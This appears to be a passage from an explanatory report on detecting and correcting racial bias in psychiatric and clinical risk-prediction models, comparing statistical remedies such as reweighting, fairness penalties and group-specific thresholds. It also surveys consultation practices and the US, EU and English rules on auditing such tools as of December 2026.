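A newer test outside psychiatry had mixed results. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) predicted which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. They weighted patients by race alone, rather than by race and outcome, and added information to the model about which data were missing. The gap between groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, and AUC fell from 0.648 to 0.640. But the ratio they used to compare error rates between groups, where 1 means equal, worsened from 0.44 to 0.29. In a second dataset of insurance claims, the gap in the share of patients flagged grew slightly.

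### Fairness penalties and adversarial training

Developers can also change what the model tries to achieve during training. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

total loss = prediction error + η × unfairness

In Utrecht, Mosteiro and colleagues penalized predictions that depended on gender. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, η, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. With η at 25, the average gap shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8, but balanced accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.3%. Reweighting had produced a smaller gap and higher balanced accuracy than this penalty did.

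A constraint is stricter than a penalty because it sets a limit on the gap. One common method, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, checks whether the gap exceeds the limit, changes how much each patient's data counts, and trains again. This produces a set of models, and the software picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical patients can get different decisions. That may be tolerable for a reminder call, but a hospital would struggle to justify restraining a patient based on a random choice of model.

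Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts the outcome, and the second predicts the patient's race from the first one's output. Training penalizes the first model whenever the second predicts correctly, so the first model's scores come to reveal less about race. If true risks differ between groups, this can also hide real risk. None of the mental health studies described here tested adversarial training.

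### Recalibration and thresholds by group

The remaining statistical methods work on a finished model. Recalibration by group fits a separate correction for each group:

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and each group has its own a and b. In the earlier example of a routine update, recalibrating everyone together raised group B's average score to 2.9%, when its true risk was 2%. A separate correction for group B, with a = −0.38 and b = 1, would bring its average back to about 2% and lower a score of 10% to about 7%.

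When b is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of patients within a group, so it would not have fixed the models' poor ranking of patients with no recorded race in Coley's study. It also needs enough outcomes in each group to estimate a and b. Because it can only match scores to the recorded label, any faults in the label remain.

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes who gets flagged without changing the scores. A hospital can do this even when a vendor's licence forbids changes to the model. But staff have to know each patient's group when they make a decision, and patients with no recorded race have no group threshold. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* proposes a new way to adjust thresholds for depression models, and notes that only a handful of psychiatric studies have tried to correct bias.

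### Three methods compared on opioid treatment

The most thorough mental health comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who used 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid use disorder in the United States to predict who would leave treatment early. Black patients left early in 60% of episodes and White patients in 53%, but the difference in false positive rates was far larger. The table gives the false positive gap in percentage points.

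| Model | No correction | Reweighting | Fairness constraint | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | – | 19.9 |

Separate thresholds did best in three models and failed in the fourth, a neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, so changing the threshold could affect few patients. The fairness constraint doesn't work with that kind of network.

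Reweighting achieved its results with small changes to the weights. The formula above gives a weight of 0.90 to Black patients who left early and 1.15 to those who did not, while both weights for White patients are within 3% of 1. These small changes probably had a large effect because the models were weak (the best AUC was 0.69) and many patients had scores close to the threshold.

Reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients from 5.3 to 7.5 points in the boosted trees, according to the paper's figures, although the text describes the change as a reduction.

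Some of the false positives may have been patients who did leave treatment early, but for reasons the label excluded. The researchers counted only patients who dropped out or stopped attending as leaving early. Patients who were expelled, went to jail or died counted as negatives, alongside those who finished treatment. If the model flagged a man who was jailed a month later, that would count as a false alarm. If Black patients were jailed or expelled more often, part of the original gap came from the label, and equalising the rates would hide that.

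### When separate thresholds help and when they harm

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested separate thresholds much more widely, though not in psychiatry. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, a benchmark collection, health care and education. Two used the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. Software chose thresholds meant to give each group the same flag rate (demographic parity).

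The thresholds tended to narrow large gaps and widen small ones. They narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where flag rates originally differed by more than 20 points, and widened it in three of the four where the original gap was under 5 points. Narla concludes that applying a constraint to a model that is already nearly fair can create the harm it is meant to prevent. The three increases were small, however, at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points.

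None of the five failures among the large gaps held up under closer checking. Four came from tiny groups. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compares the highest and lowest groups regardless of size. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, all four gaps narrowed. The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train a random forest, which had nearly memorised them. With thresholds chosen on other records, that gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7. In the health care data, the random forest's gap rose from 8.9 to 25.3 points when thresholds were chosen on the training records, but fell from 8.6 to 3.7 when they were chosen on other records.

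A psychiatric service could easily make both errors, because its groups are small and it may want to use every record for training. Mosteiro and colleagues left thresholds out of their study for that reason.

A model with equal rates across groups can also be much worse than the one it replaced. In the consumer loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but only by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla also changed how the software weighed the two kinds of error when adding the constraint, and this caused part of the increase. On a ward, a tenfold rise in flags would be a serious problem even if it affected every group equally.

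### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups will go on to attempt suicide.

| | Before | Levelling down | Levelling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, group B | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| People flagged before an attempt | 200 | 160 | 240 |

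Both remedies meet equal opportunity exactly, but levelling down leaves 40 more people without a call. Levelling down is easier, though, because raising group A's threshold requires no extra resources, whereas lowering group B's means more calls and more false alarms.

Something like this happened in the opioid study. The false positive rates given here are approximate, calculated from the difference and ratio that Wang and colleagues report. In the boosted trees, reweighting lowered the rate for Black patients from 57% to 37% and raised it for White patients from 30% to 34%. Separate thresholds brought the two rates to about 38% and 37%. In some of the other tests, the rate rose for both groups.

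Whether the correction helped Black patients depends on what a flag leads to. In this study, flagged patients would get reminders, counselling or help with transport. Before any correction, the boosted trees flagged about 79% of the Black patients who left early and 56% of the White patients who did. Cutting Black patients' false alarms by 20 points almost certainly meant missing more of those who were about to leave. The correction may therefore have taken some help away from Black patients, though it would have protected them if flags led to sanctions.

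Auditors can catch levelling down by reporting each group's results before and after a change, as well as the gap. A hospital can rule out any change that makes a group worse off on the primary measure. That rule is hard to keep when a programme has a fixed number of places, because every extra place given to one group comes from another. In that case, the people running the programme should say openly who loses and why.

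### Should race be a predictor?

Many American health systems are taking race out of their clinical formulas. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a US health policy organisation, reports that more specialties and institutions have been turning away from tools that use race. The main argument for this is that race is a social and political category with no biological basis. An earlier KFF brief, *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, adds that genetic ancestry matches the usual racial categories poorly. A formula that adjusts for race can therefore lead clinicians to mistake a social disadvantage for a biological trait.

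The main argument against removing race from an algorithm is that doing so can make predictions worse for the people it is meant to protect. In its guidance on removing harmful race-based algorithms, the digital medicine society DiMe lists this among the objections reformers should expect. DiMe favours relevant, evidence-based factors over broad racial categories. That is a good answer where those factors are recorded, but psychiatric records seldom include measures of discrimination or difficulty getting an appointment.

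Either side can be right, depending on why the recorded rates differ. Suppose group X makes up a tenth of patients, and the model has no other information that distinguishes X from the remaining patients.

| | Group X | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The difference is real** | | |
| True risk | 10% | 5% |
| Score with race | 10% | 5% |
| Score without race | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| **Clinicians miss half of X's cases** | | |
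| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Score with race | 5% | 10% |
| Score without race | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If staff call everyone with a score above 8%, removing race from the model means they stop calling people in group X in the first case and start calling them in the second.

The diabetes prevention example resembles the first case, since leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate Asian participants' risk. The Medicaid model for postpartum depression looks more like the second. Removing race from it raised Black women's flag rate from 0.31 to 0.61 times White women's rate and shrank the sensitivity gap from 19 points to 5. Reweighting brought the flag-rate ratio closer to parity, at 0.79.

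Removing demographic variables from a model often achieves less than supporters or critics expect, because other predictors carry the same information. When Wang and colleagues retrained their models without race and the other demographic variables, overall performance hardly changed and the gaps remained. The data still included other predictors, such as region, source of referral and employment.

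How developers remove race also matters. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a team that tried two methods on a postpartum depression model before deploying it. One kept the original formula and set every patient's race inputs to zero, which scores everyone as if they belonged to the reference group. The other retrained the model without race, which lets the remaining predictors take over some of its weight. Anderson and colleagues describe a halfway option. In 2020, the developers of UTICalc, the urinary infection calculator, kept race in the formula but added an alert for cases in which race alone had decided the recommendation.

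For suicide models, the obvious test would be to compare REACH VET 2.0's sensitivity in each racial group with and without race and ethnicity as predictors, but the published summary of the research does not include this comparison.

For outreach tools, developers should build versions with and without race and compare them in each group, ideally against a second measure of the outcome. The case for leaving race out is stronger when a flag can lead to restraint. A ward that restricts a calm patient partly because other people of the same race had more recorded incidents is punishing the patient for what others did, and staff habits may have shaped those records.

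### Changing what a flag triggers, or withdrawing the model

A hospital can reduce the harm from a gap without changing the model, by changing how staff respond to its flags. At the Toronto aggression model's false positive rates, eight hours of seclusion for each flag would add up to 552 hours per 1,000 incident-free days for Black patients and 320 hours for White patients. If each flag led to a 15-minute conversation with a nurse instead, the totals would be about 17 hours and 10 hours. The gap in false positive rates would be the same, but an extra conversation does a calm patient little harm and may do some good.

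This remedy works only if staff follow it. A nurse who knows that a patient has a high score may be quicker to call for restraint when the patient raises his voice, even if the policy is to use the score only as a prompt to talk. The ward should therefore record every restriction and compare how often staff restrain flagged and unflagged patients in each group.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when no version of it stays within the tolerated gap without making some group worse off, or when it predicts too poorly to be worth correcting. The phone-based depression model, with an AUC of 0.55, predicted too poorly. Reweighting might have evened out its errors, but it would not have made the predictions useful.

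Before withdrawing a model, a hospital should compare the model's errors in each group with those of the method staff would use instead. That method may have similar gaps, as nurses' ratings did in Toronto.

### Do patients do better afterwards?

The mental health studies described here all tested their remedies on past records, so they show that a gap in predictions can shrink, but not that fewer people in the underserved group attempted suicide, left treatment or spent time in seclusion. Wang and colleagues call for prospective studies and trials in working clinics to test whether the remedies improve such outcomes.

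The closest evidence comes from other branches of medicine. Anderson and colleagues' results for UTICalc came from a decision model rather than observed outcomes in children. Observed results are available in kidney care, where twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area stopped adjusting for race in four clinical tools, including one that estimates kidney function. *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, published by AONL, an organisation for nurse leaders, reports that 721 patients then moved onto or up the transplant list. Of these, 63 received a kidney during 2023, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

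Those 63 transplants benefited the people who got them. But donated kidneys are scarce, and some of these would otherwise have gone to other patients on the list. The change made the waiting list fairer without necessarily increasing the number of people treated. The same would be true of suicide outreach with a fixed number of places.

A direct test in psychiatry would randomly assign clinics to the original model or the corrected one and compare outcomes in each group. The trial would have to be large. If 2% of an underserved group attempted suicide each year and the corrected model reduced that to 1.6%, researchers would need about 17,000 patients from that group in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to account for similarities between patients at the same clinic. Completed appointments and new safety plans are much more common than suicide attempts,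 so a smaller trial could at least show whether the extra flags led to more care.

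## Who reviews an audit, and what does the law require?

Usually the hospital that uses a model has to review it, and patients seldom have a say. As of December 2026, US law forbids discrimination through clinical prediction models, but none of the American, European or English rules described here requires a hospital to compare missed cases or false alarms by race. Hospitals therefore decide how closely to review their models, and some of their decisions are about values rather than statistics.

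### What statistics cannot settle

An auditor can calculate how many patients a model misses in each group, but it takes judgment to decide whether anyone should predict the outcome at all, which error is worse, which groups to examine and how large a gap is tolerable. Patients, families, ward staff and community bodies each have relevant knowledge, but it can inform these decisions only if the hospital asks for it early enough.

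| Choice | When to ask | Patients and families | Ward staff | Community bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to predict the outcome | Before building or buying a model | Whether they would want the help, or fear the consequences | What they would do differently after a flag | How police and other services have used similar records |
| Which error is worse | Before choosing the main measure and threshold | What seclusion or a missed call does to a person | What injuries and false alarms cost | Whether people would start avoiding care |
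| Which groups to compare | Before the analysis, and again after it | Circumstances the record leaves out | Whose incidents staff record most readily | Local groups hidden inside broad categories |
| What gap is tolerable | Before anyone sees results | Whether they would accept the model on those terms | Whether the planned response is workable | Whether the group that bears the errors would accept them |

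Disagreement about which error is worse can decide whether a hospital should use a model. Suppose staff think that missing an assault is nine times as harmful as restricting a calm patient. By the threshold formula given earlier, they should act when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Former patients might think a missed assault is only twice as harmful, which puts the threshold at 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. In the Toronto aggression data, roughly 14% to 17% of flags were correct for Black, White and Middle Eastern patients. Restricting everyone the model flagged would therefore do more good than harm by the staff's values, but not by the patients'. More data would not resolve this disagreement, so the hospital has to decide whose values count and should publish the result under both sets of values.

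Whether to predict violence at all depends partly on mental health law. In *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025) note that many countries allow involuntary admission when a person is a danger to others, while Italy, Spain and Sweden instead use criteria such as the need for treatment. Where danger is a ground for detention, a violence score could become evidence for detaining someone. Lee and colleagues also say it is still unclear whether existing violence checklists reduce violence, so a ward could reasonably decide to put its effort elsewhere.

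Nurses can explain what a risk score would replace in their work. In *Doubt or punish*, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues studied a pilot of a violence prediction algorithm in two acute psychiatric clinics in the Netherlands, where staff sometimes respond to the risk of violence by isolating or sedating patients. The nurses doubted warning signs and looked for other explanations because they didn't want to punish a patient needlessly. The algorithm flagged patients before any warning signs appeared, which left nurses with nothing to question. An audit of error rates would not have revealed this difference between the algorithm and the nurses' practice.

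### The Predictive Care project

The best-documented attempt to combine an audit with observation on the ward comes from CAMH, the Toronto hospital. *Predictive care* (Sikstrom, Maslej and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to test a model that predicts violence in emergency psychiatry for bias across combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. The plan also included an ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work over a long period and interview them. The study aimed to learn how social and clinical biases get into the records that train the model.

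An audit relies on recorded incidents, while an observer can see which incidents staff don't record. The statistical half of the plan corresponds to the fairness analysis described earlier. There is less to report from the observation. The project has had little effect on patients so far because aggression models are still in research.

The project may have more influence on hospital policy. Several of the same researchers worked with Lee on a plan to review the literature on the ethics and law of violence prediction. Clinicians, data scientists, ethicists, anthropologists and people with lived experience developed the review's research question together. After the review, the team intends to study lawyers, psychiatrists and civilians involved in Ontario's tribunal for involuntary treatment. It also intends to share the results with CAMH as the hospital writes its rules for AI, but the plan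 does not give anyone the power to reject a tool.

CAMH's readmission project also has a governance framework, which Lustig and colleagues say covers ethics, transparency and fairness. They prefer models whose workings staff can understand.

### Other ways of involving people

Stanford Health Care, a US hospital system, asks patients and staff about AI tools it is considering. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes three of these reviews. None of the tools was psychiatric, though one predicted readmission. The researchers spoke to 28 people, eight of them in two patient focus groups, and asked whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed.

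The answers produced 11 at-risk groups, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances. By contrast, of the 73 published health care fairness studies the researchers reviewed, 90% used demographic groups, 19% socioeconomic ones and 14% clinical ones. Interviews can therefore add groups that an auditor working from a standard list would miss. But the 11 groups reflect where people expect harm, so an auditor would still have to measure the model's errors in each one.

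Stanford's process can affect which tools go ahead. The hospital has reported that two of the first six tools it assessed moved into planning and implementation, which is more than most hospitals publish about their decisions. The assessments also cover cost and usefulness, so the figure doesn't show how much patients' views influenced these decisions.

Fields and colleagues want stronger rules for psychiatric algorithms in particular. They propose four principles:

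- Developers must include Black researchers and community members.
- Auditors must test rigorously for anti-Black bias.
- Developers must disclose how an algorithm uses data on race.
- Someone must be accountable for equitable outcomes for Black patients.

The first principle would involve community members before developers choose the label and predictors, when changes are easiest to make. The proposal has not been tested, and a hospital adopting it would have to decide what to do when community members and developers disagree.

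National organisations can reach far more people than a hospital panel. According to San Bernardino American News' *New NAACP Report Warns AI Could Deepen Health Disparities in Black Communities* (2026), the civil rights organisation NAACP and the drug company Sanofi drew on national data and input from nearly 23,000 people. One-third of Black adults expected AI to worsen racial bias in health care, yet Black adults were significantly more likely than White adults to ask AI for mental health advice. Because these findings concern AI in general, a hospital can use them to choose its questions but not to judge whether a local suicide model is acceptable.

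### Is consultation late and powerless?

Critics of consultation say organisations often ask for opinions after making the important decisions. Sherry Arnstein made a version of this argument about American city planning in 1969, when she classed consultation without assurance of influence as tokenism.

Research on health AI partly supports the critics. In *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 equity-focused empirical studies, including Coley's study of suicide models. Only two addressed equity in deploying the model, and none reported on the team's diversity. The search ended in April 2022, so practice may have improved since. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite interviews in which software developers said they often discovered unfairness only after release.

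REACH VET is evidence for both sides of the question of whether consultation has any effect. VA took eight years after launch to add the risk factors that women veterans wanted, which is a long delay. But outsiders did get VA to change the model, which suggests that consultation can have an effect.

The White Mountain Apache Tribe had a stronger position in the Indian Health Service study because its approval came before the research, and a community that can refuse has more influence than one that can only comment. Similarly, a panel that sees the audit plan before the results can decide how large a gap to tolerate. If it sees only the final table, it will probably face pressure to accept whatever gap the table shows.

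There are reasonable objections to giving a panel a veto. A few volunteers may not represent other patients, and the most unwell may be unable to attend. Vetoing an outreach programme could lead to deaths if the model finds people whom nobody else would have called. A hospital could instead let the panel delay a launch and require the medical director to answer its objections in writing. The case for a full veto is stronger when a model's output can lead to patients being restrained, since a delay leaves them with the care they already have.

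### The duties in December 2026

The table lists the main official rules. HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Subgroup testing or monitoring | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Health programmes that HHS funds or runs | Reasonable efforts to find certain tools and reduce discrimination; no set test | HHS Office for Civil Rights |
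| Health software certification, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | Disclosure and risk management; no set measures | The HHS office for health IT (ONC) |
| Medical device law | Makers of software that counts as a device | Subgroup results and monitoring recommended in draft guidance | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Budget office memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including VA | Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI; no set comparison by race | Each agency |
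| Illinois therapy law | People and companies offering therapy | None | State licensing department |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Checks for bias in data, and monitoring; not yet in force for medical devices | National authorities |
| Patient and Carer Race Equality Framework | NHS mental health providers in England | Comparison of care by ethnicity, not of models | NHS England and the Care Quality Commission |

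### The US non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the term includes paper flowcharts as well as software. A nurse's checklist for assessing the risk of violence therefore probably counts too.

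Besides the general ban, the rule creates two continuing duties. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply.

The duty to identify tools applies to models that use a protected characteristic as an input. Most psychiatric models use age or sex, so they are covered. A model that reads notes and has no field for any protected characteristic might not be, however much its performance differs by race, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule doesn't name a performance measure or say how large a gap is acceptable, so a hospital could argue that it had made reasonable efforts without ever comparing sensitivity by race.

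In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. The rule on this topic, section 92.210, is not among the parts listed in the official Federal Register notice (2026), which confirms that the remaining provisions are in force.

It is less certain how actively the government will enforce these requirements. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which made its intentions less clear. In April 2025, the president also ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. Most gaps that auditors find would fall under disparate impact, because developers seldom intend them.

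The 2024 rule does not cover REACH VET because VA is a separate department from HHS. VA must instead follow an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo classifies AI that assesses patients' risk as high-impact by default, so an agency must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and seek feedback from users and the public. Each agency oversees its own compliance and can grant itself waivers.

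### The end of federal disclosure rules

Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, lists among them who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how developers validated it and how they would monitor it. Developers have also had to manage each tool's risks. ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, abolished both duties in its HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

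The disclosure rules had gaps even before ONC withdrew them. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that ONC set no baselines, measures or thresholds. A developer could therefore report whichever fairness measure made its model look best. The firm also explains that the rules did not cover tools that hospitals built for themselves.

ONC said it was withdrawing the rules because clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC also said it had no public evidence that disclosure had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

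A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the labels were mainly for hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not for bedside clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) argued in a letter to ONC that labels can reveal whether a tool may produce biased results, for instance by describing its training data.

The critics have the better argument. ONC is right that evidence of benefit was missing, but the labels had existed for only about a year when it proposed to abolish them. That gave hospitals little time to buy a tool, find a fault and publish the result. Relying on the non-discrimination rule is also awkward. The Office for Civil Rights said when it issued the rule that it might judge a hospital's efforts partly by whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination. From 28 December, a hospital buying certified software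 might get that information only if its contract requires it.

### The FDA and the states

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside that definition if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. According to Nonalgorithmic, many of the decision tools inside health records are exempt from FDA review.

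In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI that does count as a device. It recommends testing performance in subgroups and planning how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance does not bind developers, though a company that ignores it may have more trouble getting its product authorised. The agency also lets developers submit a plan for future updates, so that each update doesn't need a new application. The plan could require results for every racial group before an update goes live.

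When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Organisations representing doctors and hospitals want the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because they argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

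State laws have mostly dealt with chatbots rather than risk scores. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000, but it did not require anyone to compare performance between groups. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required many users of high-risk AI to assess it for discrimination. Legislators later delayed it, so hospitals there need to check which version applies.

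### Europe and England

The EU AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check it before sale. That would cover much of the software that predicts suicide or relapse. Emergency triage software is also high-risk. Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and monitor the system after sale. Their instructions must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a phrase that is open to interpretation. Hospitals will have to monitor the system according to the instructions and assign trained people to oversee it.

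European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which makes auditing harder. The Act also allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems when no other data would do, subject to strict safeguards. This permission is of little use where health services never recorded ethnicity.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Under either date, they do not yet bind the maker of a psychiatric risk model sold as a medical device. For emergency triage software, the original date was August 2026 and the proposed date was December 2027.

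England has no equivalent AI law, but its mental health services have specific duties on race. In 2023, NHS England launched the Patient and Carer Race Equality Framework and made it mandatory for all providers of NHS mental health care. They must examine data on access, experience and outcomes by ethnicity, involve patients and carers from ethnic minorities, and act on what they find. The Care Quality Commission considers the framework when it inspects these providers.

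The framework could support an audit, although it wasn't designed for prediction models and doesn't require anyone to test one. A trust that already counts restraints by ethnicity can check whether the numbers change after it introduces an aggression model. Patients and carers involved in the framework could also review the audit plan, so the trust wouldn't need to set up a new panel.

English equality law may go further. Public bodies, including NHS trusts, must consider how their policies affect different racial groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the manufacturer's assurances were not enough. A trust that bought a model for predicting violence without asking for results by ethnicity would be open to a similar challenge,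 although no court appears to have ruled on a psychiatric model.

### What the law leaves to hospitals

A hospital can comply with most of these rules and still not know whether its model misses suicidal patients more often in one racial group than in others. The rules do not specify a primary measure, a minimum number of cases or a maximum acceptable gap between groups, all of which belong in an audit plan. They also give little guidance on when a hospital should suspend a model because the gap is widening.

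Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals replace the abolished labels with contract terms. A purchase agreement could require the developer to disclose its training data, validation results and monitoring plan, and again with every update. A psychiatric hospital could also require the sensitivity and false positive rate for each group at the threshold it intends to use, with the number of cases behind each figure.

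Large hospital systems can insist on such terms more easily than small clinics. According to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026), HHS leaders said in June 2026 that the health sector wanted help governing and evaluating AI tools. Making developers responsible for all testing, as the providers' organisations propose for generative AI, would relieve small clinics but wouldn't be enough. A developer can test a model on many hospitals' data, which gives it more cases in small groups. But the hospital has to check whether nurses on a particular ward restrain flagged Black patients more often than flagged White ones, because the developer can't see this.

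Public records of such checks can show how often clinicians overrule a model. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, is piloting AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records obtained through a lawsuit show that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians then overturned more than half of its decisions not to approve treatment, which raised the approval rate to 84%. A psychiatric hospital could voluntarily publish similar records, showing how often staff overrode a model's flags in each group, how often a flag led to restraint, and how the hospital responded to its patient panel's objections.
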